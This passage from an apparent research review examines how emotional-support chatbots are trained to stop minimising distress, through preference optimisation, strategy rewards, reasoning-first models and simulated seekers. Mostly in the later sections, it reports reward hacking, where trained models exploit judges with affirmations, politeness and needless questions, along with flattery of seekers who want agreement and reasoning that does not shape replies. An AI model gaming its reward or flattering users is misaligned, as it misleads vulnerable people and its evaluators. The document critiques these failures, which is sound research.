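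Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on many such pairs. Earlier methods used people's preferences to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to skip both steps and train on the pairs directly. For each pair, training minimises this loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

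Here $x$ is the conversation, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model being trained gives a reply with probability $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy from before DPO gives it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. On a logarithmic scale, $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ measure how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each reply. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1.

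At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the reply about quiet lunches and halves that of the reply about new friends. The loss falls to 0.41 if $\beta$ is 0.5, but only to 0.63 if $\beta$ is 0.1. With a larger $\beta$, a small shift lowers the loss more, so there is less to gain from moving further from the copy.

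The loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two replies, so it can fall even if the preferred reply becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. The model can also learn any difference between the replies, not just the intended one. In the pair above, only the preferred reply asks a question and only the rejected one has an exclamation mark. After many pairs like this, a model might ask more questions and drop the exclamation marks but still minimise the person's feelings in a calmer tone.

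Well-chosen pairs could prevent this. For example, "There will be other opportunities" suits the student who missed out on a summer internship, while "It must feel as if a whole part of your life is over" suits the 61-year-old whose factory has closed. If the training set pairs these two replies for both posts, each reply is preferred once and rejected once, so the model can get both pairs right only by using the post as well as the wording of the replies.

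### Muffin: penalising a model's own bad replies

Before the newer work on misguided positivity, *Muffin* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained models to avoid unhelpful replies. The researchers started with five existing support models trained on ESConv. Each model wrote ten replies to every conversation in its training data, and a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA labelled each reply as helpful or unhelpful. Further training penalised a model unless its helpful replies were more probable than its unhelpful ones by at least a small margin. The researchers also kept the usual SFT loss so that the models would not drift too far from the human replies.

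Each model wrote its own bad replies, so the training targeted faults that model had. By the paper's strict criteria, about 30% of the replies from one of the five models were unhelpful. Wang and colleagues report that their method significantly reduced such replies.

A reply counted as unhelpful if it showed no empathy, used a counselling technique that tends to backfire (such as giving advice without permission) or made no sense in context. LLaMA, trained on EPITOME's grades, scored empathy, and a reply failed only if it got a 0 on all three scales. "Sleeplessness can result in upsetness", written to someone who is upset, fails, but "Everything will be fine" passes because EPITOME gives it a 1 for emotional reaction. The test for technique might catch some minimising advice, but generic reassurance could pass all three tests. Unhelpful replies could therefore become less common without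 minimising ones doing so.

### COPES: eleven kinds of bad reply

Chandra and colleagues included minimising explicitly. For each post, their dataset, COPES, pairs the answer merged from the forum's comments with a rejected reply. GPT-4.1 wrote the rejected replies to match eleven harmful types. Four of these are close to the faults that Almajed and ALdayel studied:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotion invalidation | "You're overreacting. It's not that serious." |
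| Misguided positivity | "Everything happens for a reason, just stay positive." |
| Minimisation | "Other people have it way worse than you." |
| Unsolicited advice | "You should just quit your job and move on." |

The other seven include moralising, turning the conversation to oneself and telling seekers that they cannot cope.

After SFT on the preferred replies, the three small models were trained with DPO on the pairs. Nearly all of the rise in strategy alignment, the share of a reply's recommendations that match the forum's, came from SFT. Adding DPO changed Qwen's score from 0.47 to 0.48 and MediPhi's from 0.48 to 0.47, while Gemma's stayed at 0.50.

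DPO had a clearer effect on another measure, which compares the topics of a reply with those of the preferred reply. This topical alignment rose for some kinds of post and fell for others after SFT alone, but after DPO it was lower than before any training for all three models. The largest drop was 32.5%, for Gemma on posts about trauma and abuse, where SFT alone had lowered alignment by 3.4%. Chandra and colleagues describe a move towards broader themes of peer support. DPO was supposed to remove generic reassurance, but it may have added some if the models replaced details of the seeker's situation with general encouragement.

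The overall shift from emotion-focused to practical advice did not extend to every kind of post. On posts about trauma and abuse, SFT lowered the share of emotion-focused advice by 20.8% for Gemma but raised it by 15.1% for MediPhi and 2.8% for Qwen. Emotion-focused advice here means suggestions for calming down, such as putting on music or going for a walk, so a model could give less of it and still acknowledge feelings just as often. The preferred replies may have contributed to the overall shift, since GPT-4.1's instructions for writing them asked for "actionable" advice and discouraged therapy language such as "hold space".

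Strategy alignment is a poor measure of minimising. It scores only the recommendations in each reply, which a language model extracted from statements with an action verb, ignoring questions. Adding "It's not that serious" to a good reply would leave its score unchanged, and a reply that acknowledged the seeker's loneliness and asked about it might contain nothing to score. The other measures don't count minimising either. Counting the eleven types in the models' replies before and after DPO would show whether minimising became rarer.

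### Choosing which replies to reject

DPO may have changed so little because the rejected replies were too obviously bad. GPT-4.1 was told to write "unhelpful, illogical, and non-actionable" advice, with at least three useless suggestions per reply. The models had already learned to imitate sensible advice, so they would rarely have written anything like that. Making a very improbable reply even less probable lowers the loss but hardly changes what a model writes. The two replies in each pair also differed in usefulness, not only in kindness, so a model could do well on them by giving practical advice a higher probability.

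*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) provides better evidence that the choice of rejected replies matters. It concerns motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people who are unsure about changing a habit such as drinking. When a client argues against changing, a counsellor can fail by dropping the subject or by arguing back. The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on pairs in which the rejected replies had only one of these faults.

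Before training, the three models dropped the subject in 3% to 8.5% of their replies and confronted the client in 24% to 60%. Training them not to drop the subject had no effect, because they rarely did. Training them not to confront the client made all three worse at keeping the conversation on the client's goal, in every training run, and made only two better at respecting the client's position. Asking the models in the prompt to respect the client's position, without any training, made them better at it without the loss of focus.

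Training a model only to avoid minimising could involve a similar trade-off, because the model might start to dwell on problems or agree that everything is hopeless. The rejected replies should therefore also include some that endorse a mistaken belief, such as one telling a grieving owner that the cheese killed their cat. It would also help to count how often the model minimises before training, since there is little to correct if it seldom does, and to take the rejected replies from its own output.

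### Choosing a strategy before writing

A language model writes from left to right, so whatever it writes first influences the rest. If it names a support strategy before its reply, as Liu and colleagues' models did, the probability of the whole output is

$$P(s, y \mid h) = P(s \mid h)\,P(y \mid h, s)$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far, $s$ the strategy and $y$ the reply. If the model chooses "question" for the person eating lunch alone, it will probably ask something instead of promising new friends. A strategy is also easier to score than a reply, because researchers can compare it with the one the human supporter used.

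Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve this choice and reduce strategy preference bias. In their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model answers the same message several times. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

They wanted the model to be confident when it could choose well and to try alternatives when it could not. To find out which was the case, they had the model answer each conversation ten times. The confidence score $c$ is the share of these answers with the same strategy as the human supporter's. The entropy $e$ measures how widely the ten choices are spread. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the model after SFT, the reward is

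$$r = \begin{cases} c + 1 - e/\log |S| & \text{if } c > 0 \\ e/\log |S| & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of strategies, eight for ESConv. Suppose the human supporter asked a question, while the model asks one in three of its ten answers and reassures the seeker in the other seven. Then $c$ is 0.3, $e$ is about 0.61 and the reward is about 1.01. If the model asked a question every time, the reward would be 2. If it reassured the seeker every time, the reward would be 0, and it could earn more by trying other strategies.

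The published formula would give all ten answers almost the same reward, because both $c$ and $e$ describe the ten answers together. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so the researchers' program presumably scores the answers more individually than the formula does.

On ESConv, the method made both models choose support strategies more like the human supporters did and spread their choices more evenly. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only correct choices and formatting, did little to reduce the models' bias toward certain strategies.

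| | After SFT | After ordinary GRPO | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy (F1 out of 100) | 22.8 | 26.5 | 28.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, bias | 1.79 | 1.73 | 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy (F1 out of 100) | 23.7 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bias | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.03 |

The accuracy is still low, though a strategy that differs from the human's is not always worse. Three annotators also compared replies from the new method and ordinary GRPO for 50 conversations. Depending on the criterion, they preferred the new method's reply in 39% to 41% of cases and GRPO's in 25% to 27%, and the rest were ties. The advantage is modest and the sample is small, but the result suggests that better choices of strategy led to better replies.

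Zhou and colleagues did not count minimising replies, and their accuracy score does not show how common such replies were. "Everything will be fine" and "You've already got through one term like this" are both reassurance, but only the second refers to anything the seeker has done. The researchers also scored a strategy as correct if it matched the one ESConv's supporters used, and those supporters reassured or advised far more often than they reflected feelings. If a supporter made a suggestion to a student with burnout, a model could match that strategy by recommending more water and a daily walk.

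### Reasoning about the seeker first

A model can also write a short analysis of the seeker's situation before it replies. *Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to do this for long posts in Chinese. *Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used conversations with simulated seekers based on real personality profiles, and *STRIDE-ED* (Ji, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used EmpatheticDialogues. In all three, SFT taught the model the format of the analysis, and reinforcement learning then rewarded some of its outputs more than others.

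| System | What the model writes before the reply | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy-R1 | The seeker's feelings and situation, their causes, what the seeker wants, and a plan | Format, and how closely the reply matches the post |
| Kardia-R1 | What the seeker means, reasoning about it, and an emotion word | Format, the emotion word, and a score for the reply |
| STRIDE-ED | A summary, an emotion word, a strategy and how to carry it out | Format, the emotion word and the strategy |

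Empathy-R1 used only 200 examples for SFT. Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, a post with a human answer and had it write an analysis connecting the two. A psychology professional reviewed the results. In the reinforcement learning stage, Qwen3-8B, the model being trained, received one point for the right format and another if its reply matched the post closely enough.

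A separate model, trained with counsellors' answers as good examples, measured this match. The bad examples included answers with the wrong emotion and stock sentences that could go with any post. The reward should therefore discourage some generic reassurance, which makes it the closest of the three to a penalty for minimising. But a reply can be both specific and dismissive. The dataset includes a question from a video editor who is afraid that AI will make their skills obsolete. The reply "AI video is nothing to worry about, because editors always adapt" dismisses that fear, but it is on the right subject and might well earn the point.

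Yuan and colleagues used a rubric-based reward, in which a language model scores each reply against written criteria. Theirs were relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with a persona, and safety. The total reward gives equal weight to the format, the emotion word and the rubric score:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{emotion}} + r_{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

A rubric is better than a label for wording at identifying replies that play down the seeker's feelings, because the judge can read the reply together with the post. This rubric has a criterion for acknowledging those feelings, but none for playing them down.

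In STRIDE-ED, the reward ignores the content of the reply altogether:

$$R = r_{\text{format}}\,(1 + r_{\text{emotion}} + r_{\text{strategy}})$$

Each term on the right is 0 or 1. An output with the right format, emotion and strategy gets the full three points, whether the reply that follows is thoughtful or minimising. Any improvement in the reply must therefore come indirectly, from the better analysis that precedes it.

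### What reinforcement learning added

All three papers compare SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, though they use different measures.

| System and model | Measure | SFT alone | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy-R1, Qwen3-8B | Word overlap with human answers (BLEU-1, from 0 to 1) | 0.249 | 0.314 |
| Kardia-R1, Qwen 2.5 7B | Empathy score from GPT-5-mini | 3.74 | 3.79 |
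| STRIDE-ED, DeepSeek 7B | Correct emotion words | 54.5% | 57.6% |

In Kardia-R1, supervised fine-tuning raised the empathy score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 2.59 to 3.74, about 96% of the total gain from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made more difference to consistency with the persona, which rose from 4.39 to 4.64. For the smallest model, Gemma-2B, reinforcement learning slightly lowered relevance and safety.

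The choice of reward mattered more than the use of reinforcement learning itself. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the rubric with a general-purpose reward model, the empathy score of Qwen 2.5 7B fell to 3.10, well below the score after SFT alone.

For Empathy-R1, SFT alone lowered the word overlap slightly below the untuned model's 0.253. Yao and colleagues think the required format made the replies rigid. Reinforcement learning without SFT raised the overlap to 0.292, less than SFT and reinforcement learning did together. But on ROUGE-L, which measures longer sequences of words shared with the human answers, the full method scored 0.045, against 0.117 for the untuned model. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign of original phrasing, but the replies may have become less like the human ones in some respects.

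The human ratings are more favourable. Twenty members of the public ranked six models' replies to posts from a sample of 100. They ranked Empathy-R1 first 44.3% of the time and the next model, untuned Qwen3-8B, first 16.3% of the time. On an older set of questions, Empathy-R1 had a smaller lead over DeepSeek-R1, at 37.5% to 28%. Empathy-R1 also finished outside the top two in 43.7% of the first set of rankings. The raters were judging replies to other people's troubles, and they considered fluency and practical suggestions as well as comfort.

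Three psychology experts judged 160 cases and preferred Kardia-R1's replies to those of GPT-4o and PsyLLM, a model built for counselling, especially for empathy and relevance. Three annotators compared 1,000 STRIDE-ED replies with those of three older systems and found STRIDE-ED's more empathetic in 46% to 53% of cases and less empathetic in 19% to 24%. The older systems date from 2019 to 2023, so this result shows little about how STRIDE-ED compares with current chatbots.

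None of these human comparisons included the version trained with SFT alone, so they show that people liked the finished systems but not that reinforcement learning was the reason. The raters also did not mark which replies played down the person's problem, so a system could have won while doing this at least as often as its rivals.

### When the analysis is right and the reply is wrong

A model can learn to write convincing reasoning without using it to choose its reply. The training examples for Empathy-R1 and STRIDE-ED increase this risk because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in them after seeing the human reply. The models therefore learned to imitate justifications for replies that people had already written.

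A sample output that Ji and colleagues present as a success shows the problem. A parent writes that their son got a B in history. When the listener congratulates them, the parent explains that this was his first grade below an A and that they had hoped for "the next Einstein". STRIDE-ED's summary correctly describes the parent as disappointed, but the model labels the emotion "surprised". It chooses to reframe the situation and explains that this will soften the sting. It then replies, "Well, that's still a great grade! I'm sure he'll do better next year," which repeats the mistake the parent had just corrected.

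The human listener in the data asked whether the son was upset and added that he might turn it around next year. That reply is hopeful too, but the question gives the parent a chance to talk about the disappointment.

Kardia-R1 has a milder version of the problem. In the paper's main example, a woman has turned down advances from her friend's boyfriend and feels bad for the friend. She asks whether the supporter has ever had a friend who ignored their boundaries. The model's analysis mentions the warmth of her personality type, but it replies that "respect builds trust" and that holding her ground protects what matters. The reply addresses neither her question nor her friend. Yuan and colleagues consider it better tuned to her than the other models' replies, but GPT-4o gave much the same reply, that respecting limits keeps friendships healthy.

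Rubric scores can become misleading in a similar way. A model trained to score well with a judge may learn which phrases earn points for empathy and use them whether or not they fit. Yuan and colleagues used different language models for the reward (Qwen3-8B) and the evaluation (GPT-5-mini), so the results don't depend on the quirks of a single judge. But both judges used the same five criteria. If both overrate a phrase such as "your feelings make sense", training the model to use it would raise both scores. The experts' preferences are better evidence that the replies improved, although the experts applied these criteria too.

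Some evidence suggests that the written analysis affects the replies. When Yao and colleagues trained a version of Empathy-R1 without it, word overlap with human answers fell from 0.314 to 0.296. Removing the reasoning from STRIDE-ED lowered the same measure from 24.7 to 22.6 out of 100. The analysis apparently makes replies a little more like human ones, but that doesn't necessarily make them supportive, because many human replies minimise the other person's distress.

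Better rubrics can also make scores more trustworthy. Chen and colleagues found that two language models often disagreed about whether a reply kept the client's goal in view, with a kappa of 0.33. When the models had to quote the words that did so, kappa rose to 0.60. On the rubric's other score, which rates attunement to the client from 0 to 3, real therapists' replies averaged 1.56 in sessions that experts had rated as high in quality and 0.49 in low-quality ones. A rubric can therefore measure something that experts recognise, at least before anyone trains a model to maximise the score.

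A rubric for minimising would require the judge to quote both the seeker's description of what is wrong and the words in the reply that play it down. For the parent's message, the judge could quote the hope for another Einstein from the post and "still a great grade" from the reply. A cheerful phrase would not justify calling a reply minimising unless it contradicted or ignored something in the post.

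To test whether the reasoning affects the reply, researchers could leave the parent's message unchanged, change the model's analysis to "the parent wants to talk about the disappointment," and have the model write a new reply. If the model still wrote that a B is a great grade, the analysis would have had little influence on the reply. None of the three papers reports such a test.

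## Training on how the seeker responds

A reward can also depend on what happens after the reply. Suppose a model tells someone who has just lost their job, "Something better will turn up." A researcher could look at whether the person then says more, answers "I suppose so" or stops writing, instead of grading the sentence itself. Training would favour replies that seemed to make people feel better. The same words could get a high reward with one person and a low one with another.

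A second language model usually plays the seeker instead of a real person, because in reinforcement learning the model being trained improves by trying out thousands of replies, including bad ones. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026) also cites a shortage of suitable real conversations and the ethical risk of having real patients talk to models about sensitive matters.

### A simulated seeker with a hidden need

In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B in this way. Their simulated seekers come from the Sentient Benchmark, a chatbot test that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had introduced shortly before in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. The two teams, both at the Chinese technology company Tencent, share several members.

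Each simulated seeker has a persona (age, occupation, hobbies and way of speaking), a detailed story about what has gone wrong, and a need that it must not reveal. The story specifies which kinds of reply should raise or lower the seeker's mood. The 500 training scenarios cover eight needs.

| What the seeker secretly wants | Training scenarios |
|---|---|
| Agreement that they are not at fault | 66 |
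| Help to reflect on what happened and grow | 66 |
| A critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| Deep empathy rather than simple comfort | 64 |
| Someone who listens attentively | 63 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that really helps | 58 |
| Sincere praise for something specific they did | 57 |

A training conversation goes as follows:

1. The simulated seeker describes the trouble, and the model replies.
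2. DeepSeek-V3, the language model that plays the seeker, works through a list of questions about the reply, such as what it is meant to convey, whether it meets the hidden need and how the character would take it.
3. DeepSeek-V3 then raises or lowers an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points.
4. It writes the seeker's next message to suit the new mood.
5. The conversation ends when the score reaches 100, when it falls so low that the seeker gives up, or after a fixed number of turns.

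The reward is the final emotion score $e_T$ as a fraction of the maximum:

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because each change in the score follows from written reasoning that anyone can inspect. But that reasoning is a language model's judgement, and unlike with a maths problem, there is no correct answer to check it against.

In an invented example, a man has spent three weekends painting his mother's new flat, and her first comment was that he should have picked a lighter colour. His hidden need is deep empathy rather than simple comfort, and his emotion score starts at 50. The model replies, "Mums are like that! At least it's finished now." This brushes off what hurt him, so the score falls to 42, and he answers only, "Yeah, I guess." The model then writes, "Three weekends of work, and the first thing you heard was what was wrong with it. Were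 you hoping she'd be pleased?" The score rises to 51, and he says that he had wanted her to feel at home. If the conversation ended there, the reward would be 0.51.

A man whose hidden need was for advice on painting over a dark wall might have given the second reply much less credit.

### Scores before and after

Wang and colleagues compared two learning algorithms. GRPO, which Zhou and colleagues also used to train the choice of strategies, compared the rewards of four conversations from each starting point. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) used one conversation from each starting point and compared its reward with a learned prediction of that reward. With each algorithm, they trained one version of the model to write out its reasoning before every reply and another to reply directly.

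They tested the results on 100 new scenarios with the same eight needs, and on small talk with simulated users.

| Model | Sentient Benchmark (0–100) | Conversations ending below 10 | Small talk (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
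| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 |

The best version of the small model came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the highest-scoring model, but only in the kind of conversation it was trained on. It remained far behind in small talk.

Reasoning before the reply added 17.5 points with PPO but only 3.7 with GRPO. Wang and colleagues report that the versions without reasoning tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". Rewarding the seeker's reaction evidently does not by itself remove generic reassurance.

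The training did little damage to the model's general abilities. For the best version, accuracy on maths problems fell from 77.8% to 76.6% and the score for following precise instructions fell from 70.4 to 68.6, while the coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0. But the researchers did not test factual accuracy or agreement with false beliefs. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also kept their general abilities, yet they got more facts wrong.

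The model's style changed substantially. A language model rated each version from −5 (focused on solutions) to 5 (focused on empathy), and the best version rose from a negative score to 4.08. Its use of what the researchers call deep empathy increased more than eightfold. That category includes recognising an unspoken concern, but also agreeing with the seeker's view and telling stories about the supporter's own life.

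Advice remained rare. Early in training, each piece of advice lowered the emotion score by about 4 points on average, but by the end advice tended to raise the score. The model had apparently learned something about when advice is welcome, not just to give less of it.

### AFlow: credit for each turn

A single reward for a whole conversation does not show which replies raised it. In the example about the flat, the reward of 0.51 covers both replies. If the model usually scores lower, training makes the minimising reply more likely too, because a better one followed it. Over many conversations this error should average out, since those without a minimising reply would tend to end with higher scores, but learning is slower and less certain as a result.

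Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, try to work out how much each turn contributed. Their system, AFlow, explores a conversation as a tree, with a choice of eight strategies at each turn, such as asking for clarification, validating an emotion or suggesting options. One language model writes the supporter's reply, a second writes the seeker's answer and a third grades the reply. The search checks how well the conversation goes for up to three turns after each choice.

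The grade is a weighted average:

$$r_t = \frac{0.1E_t + 0.1I_t + 0.1H_t + 0.2S_t}{2.5}$$

$E_t$ is the grade for empathy, $I_t$ for the quality of the information, $H_t$ for sounding natural and $S_t$ for how well the strategy suits the moment. Each goes up to 5, so a perfect reply gets a total of 1. AFlow therefore does not reward the seeker's mood directly. The simulated seeker still affects the reward, because its answers determine which replies come next and how well they fit. In one respect this reward is better suited to correcting minimising, because under the empathy rubric a reply that relies on toxic positivity gets only 2 out of 5 and one that invalidates the seeker gets 1.

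AFlow spreads these grades over the conversation with a rule borrowed from models of flow, in which value runs through the tree like water through branching pipes. Let $F(s_t)$ be the flow at point $s_t$ in the conversation, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ the probability of choosing strategy $a_t$ there. The flow that reaches the next point should be

$$F(s_{t+1}) = F(s_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

If the model satisfies this rule perfectly, the flow at each point equals the total reward of the endings that the search found beyond it. The probability of each strategy is then its share of that total reward. Suppose that asking the man a question leads to endings with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, and reassuring him leads to endings with rewards of 0.3 and 0.2. The total is 2.0, so the model should ask the question 75% of the time and reassure him 25% of the time.

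In practice, AFlow estimates the flow by multiplying the average grade from the search by a learned correction. Training then applies the rule to every stretch of a conversation, from any point $s_m$ to any later point $s_n$, by minimising

$$L = \sum_{m<n}\left(\log\frac{F(s_n)}{F(s_m)} - \sum_{i=m}^{n-1}\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^2$$

The loss is zero when the probability of each sequence of strategies matches the change in flow along it. A second term trains the model to rank the strategies at each point in the order found by the search. A question with a modest grade can then become more likely because it makes a good reply possible two turns later. Matching probability to flow also keeps the model from settling on one strategy, but it always leaves poor ones some chance of being chosen.

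Zou and colleagues started from 500 conversations in ESConv and 1,000 in ExTES, and mainly trained Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows how well each system's choice of strategy matched the reference.

| System | ESConv (F1 out of 100) | ExTES (F1 out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 59.5 | 58.9 |
| AFlow | 63.6 | 62.8 |

Without the flow rule, the ESConv score fell to 55.1, so spreading the credit over the turns seems to matter. These scores are not comparable with the 28 that Zhou and colleagues reached on ESConv with the same base model, because Zou and colleagues tested on conversations that language models had extended.

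Five people with training or experience in counselling also compared replies from 100 conversations. Overall, they preferred AFlow's replies 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o's 16.3%, and the rest were ties. The paper describes taking a majority vote on each conversation, but 100 such votes could produce only whole percentages, so the researchers must have counted differently or used another sample. Part of AFlow's advantage may come from the 12 extra model calls that the full system makes per turn to look ahead, rather than from the training.

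One of the paper's examples shows how the method could discourage repeated reassurance. A student is stuck on a thesis and thinks everyone else is doing well. A comparison system used affirmation three times in a row, and its grades fell from 0.65 to 0.58. AFlow first acknowledged how hard it is to feel behind. It then suggested that staring at a blank page may be a sign of burnout, asked whether the student had taken a break that day, and finally proposed a short one. Its grades rose from 0.65 to 0.82.

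### Do simulated seekers behave like people?

Both methods depend on language models reacting to replies, or grading them, as people would. Zou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their search ranks strategies more reliably the longer it runs. They acknowledge that the proof applies to the reward as they defined it and does not show that this reward is valid outside the simulation.

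Among other evidence for the Sentient Benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report that its emotion scores correlate at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how understood and respected a client feels. But DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire, using thoughts it had written for the simulated seekers. The correlation shows that the model's ratings are consistent with the thoughts it wrote, but not that people would feel the same way.

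In a second check, four human annotators read 100 moments from the conversations, with the same background information as the simulator, and predicted whether the seeker's mood should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time and with each other 78.5% of the time, which is good evidence that the scores usually move in a plausible direction. However, the annotators were judging how a fully described character ought to react, and real seekers may react less predictably.

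The usual complaint about simulated seekers is that they are too easy to help. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), peer supporters practised with a simulated client. Two found it unusually cooperative or emotionally stable for someone in distress, and another said that "real people don't speak in paragraphs."

Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, asked language models to play seekers with nine set characteristics, such as how much they resist advice and how much they disclose, and checked whether these showed in the conversations. For resistance and self-disclosure, models given only a prompt had F1 scores of around 0.2. Standard fine-tuning on Reddit conversations raised this to about 0.3, and the researchers' own method raised it to more than 0.4, which is still not high. When they tested seven support models with their more varied seekers,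 the support models did worse than earlier tests had suggested.

In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) could compare simulated users with real ones because most of the team works for the company that makes Ash, a mental health chatbot. They fine-tuned a simulator on up to 160,000 real sessions, then trained a classifier to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. They used DPO to train the simulator to produce messages that the classifier would label as real. After three rounds, people who saw a real and a simulated session side by side picked the real one 55% of the time, down from 67% before, where guessing would give 50%.

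The researchers then counted how often 14 versions of a chatbot made mistakes with simulated users and with real ones. When GPT-4o played the user from a prompt alone, the two rates correlated at 0.48. With the best trained simulator, the correlation was 0.82, although with only 14 chatbots the true figure could be from about 0.5 to 0.94. Prompted models played users who were unrealistically compliant, so the chatbots' faults showed up less often. A prompted model also plays RLVER's seekers. Neither study tested that version of DeepSeek, but it probably plays overly compliant users too.

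Researchers still disagree about how to make simulators more lifelike. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use a language model to judge whether a simulated message could pass for the real user's. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) calls such judges unsuited to the task and trains a small classifier instead.

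Training with tougher simulated seekers does not necessarily produce a better model. Wang and colleagues' *RLVER* includes a version of the simulator that responds well only to replies that address its hidden need. It responded well to 33.1% of replies, against 52.4% for the standard version. The best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 when it was tested with these stricter seekers, but a model trained with them from the start scored only 44.7 on the same test. The researchers suggest that a weak model gets too few positive responses from strict seekers to learn what works. If so, it might help to begin with easy seekers and make them harder as the model improves.

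### Flattery and familiar comfort

According to an appendix to *RLVER*, the standard simulated seeker may respond well to general encouragement even when the reply misses its hidden need. This is a serious weakness for a project meant to reduce minimising, because "You've got this!" can score well with a seeker who wanted advice, just as it can win approval from human raters.

The hidden needs can also reward agreement directly. In 66 of the 500 scenarios (13%), the seeker wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, so a model earns a higher reward by agreeing, whether or not the story supports it. In another 132, the seeker wants help with self-reflection or a critical look at the problem, and simple agreement should do badly. Wang and colleagues argue that this mixture makes it harder to exploit the reward with one kind of reply. This is a sensible defence against a model flattering everyone,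 but the model could still learn to flatter the seekers who most want it.

They also show that the higher scores did not come simply from longer replies, since the best version initially wrote shorter replies than the one without reasoning. But a model could still raise its scores through other shortcuts. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to imitate human conversation, with a small language model as the judge. The trained models exploited the judge through length, but also through repeated affirmations, excessive politeness and needless clarifying questions. Adding a reward based on length led to new exploits. Several of these habits are easy to mistake for emotional support, though that was not the task. The exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge.

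RLVER is particularly exposed to this problem because DeepSeek-V3 plays the seeker in both training and testing, so any phrase it overrates will raise both the training and test scores. Zhang and colleagues found that four different simulators ranked ten chatbots in a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, but none of those chatbots had been trained with DeepSeek-V3 as the seeker. A fairer test would pair the trained model with a different seeker, preferably one trained on real users, and have people count the minimising and flattering replies.

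### Feeling better and being helped

Even a perfectly realistic seeker would show only how someone feels by the end of the conversation. One of *RLVER*'s sample dialogues illustrates why this may not be enough. The user proposed an idea at work, and their boss cut them off and said it lacked depth. The user's hidden need is sincere praise and firm support.

The version trained with PPO and reasoning responds that speaking up took courage and calls it "leadership, whether people recognize it right away or not". Its replies include no question about what the idea was, so it lacks the information to judge whether the boss was right. The version without reasoning responds with a plan to write up the idea and improve it together before the user presents it again. The user keeps asking for encouragement instead, so the praise is the better response by the standard of the hidden need, though the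 improved proposal might be more useful at the next meeting.

Someone who feels humiliated may need encouragement before they can work on anything. But the reward cannot show which reply helps more, because it covers only the conversation itself. The training instructions also give the model the goal of improving its friend's mood or bringing the two of them closer. A reply such as "Could you ask a colleague what they thought of it?" might do neither right away and still be the most useful. Zhu and colleagues warn that realistic simulated users could help developers train chatbots for engagement rather than well-being.

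AFlow partly addresses this. It grades replies on practical usefulness as well as empathy, so a reply can score well without cheering the seeker up immediately. The language model that grades them still has to predict whether a suggestion will work, because the simulation ends before anyone tries it.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues report testing their trained models with people who were discussing their own troubles. Researchers could start with volunteers who have mild concerns and randomly assign them to talk to either the original model or the trained one. Right after the conversation, they would ask the volunteers how they felt. A week later, they would ask whether the problem had eased, what the volunteers had done about it, and whether the replies still seemed fair. If the trained model did better only on the first day, its reward would have trained it to provide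 little more than immediate relief.
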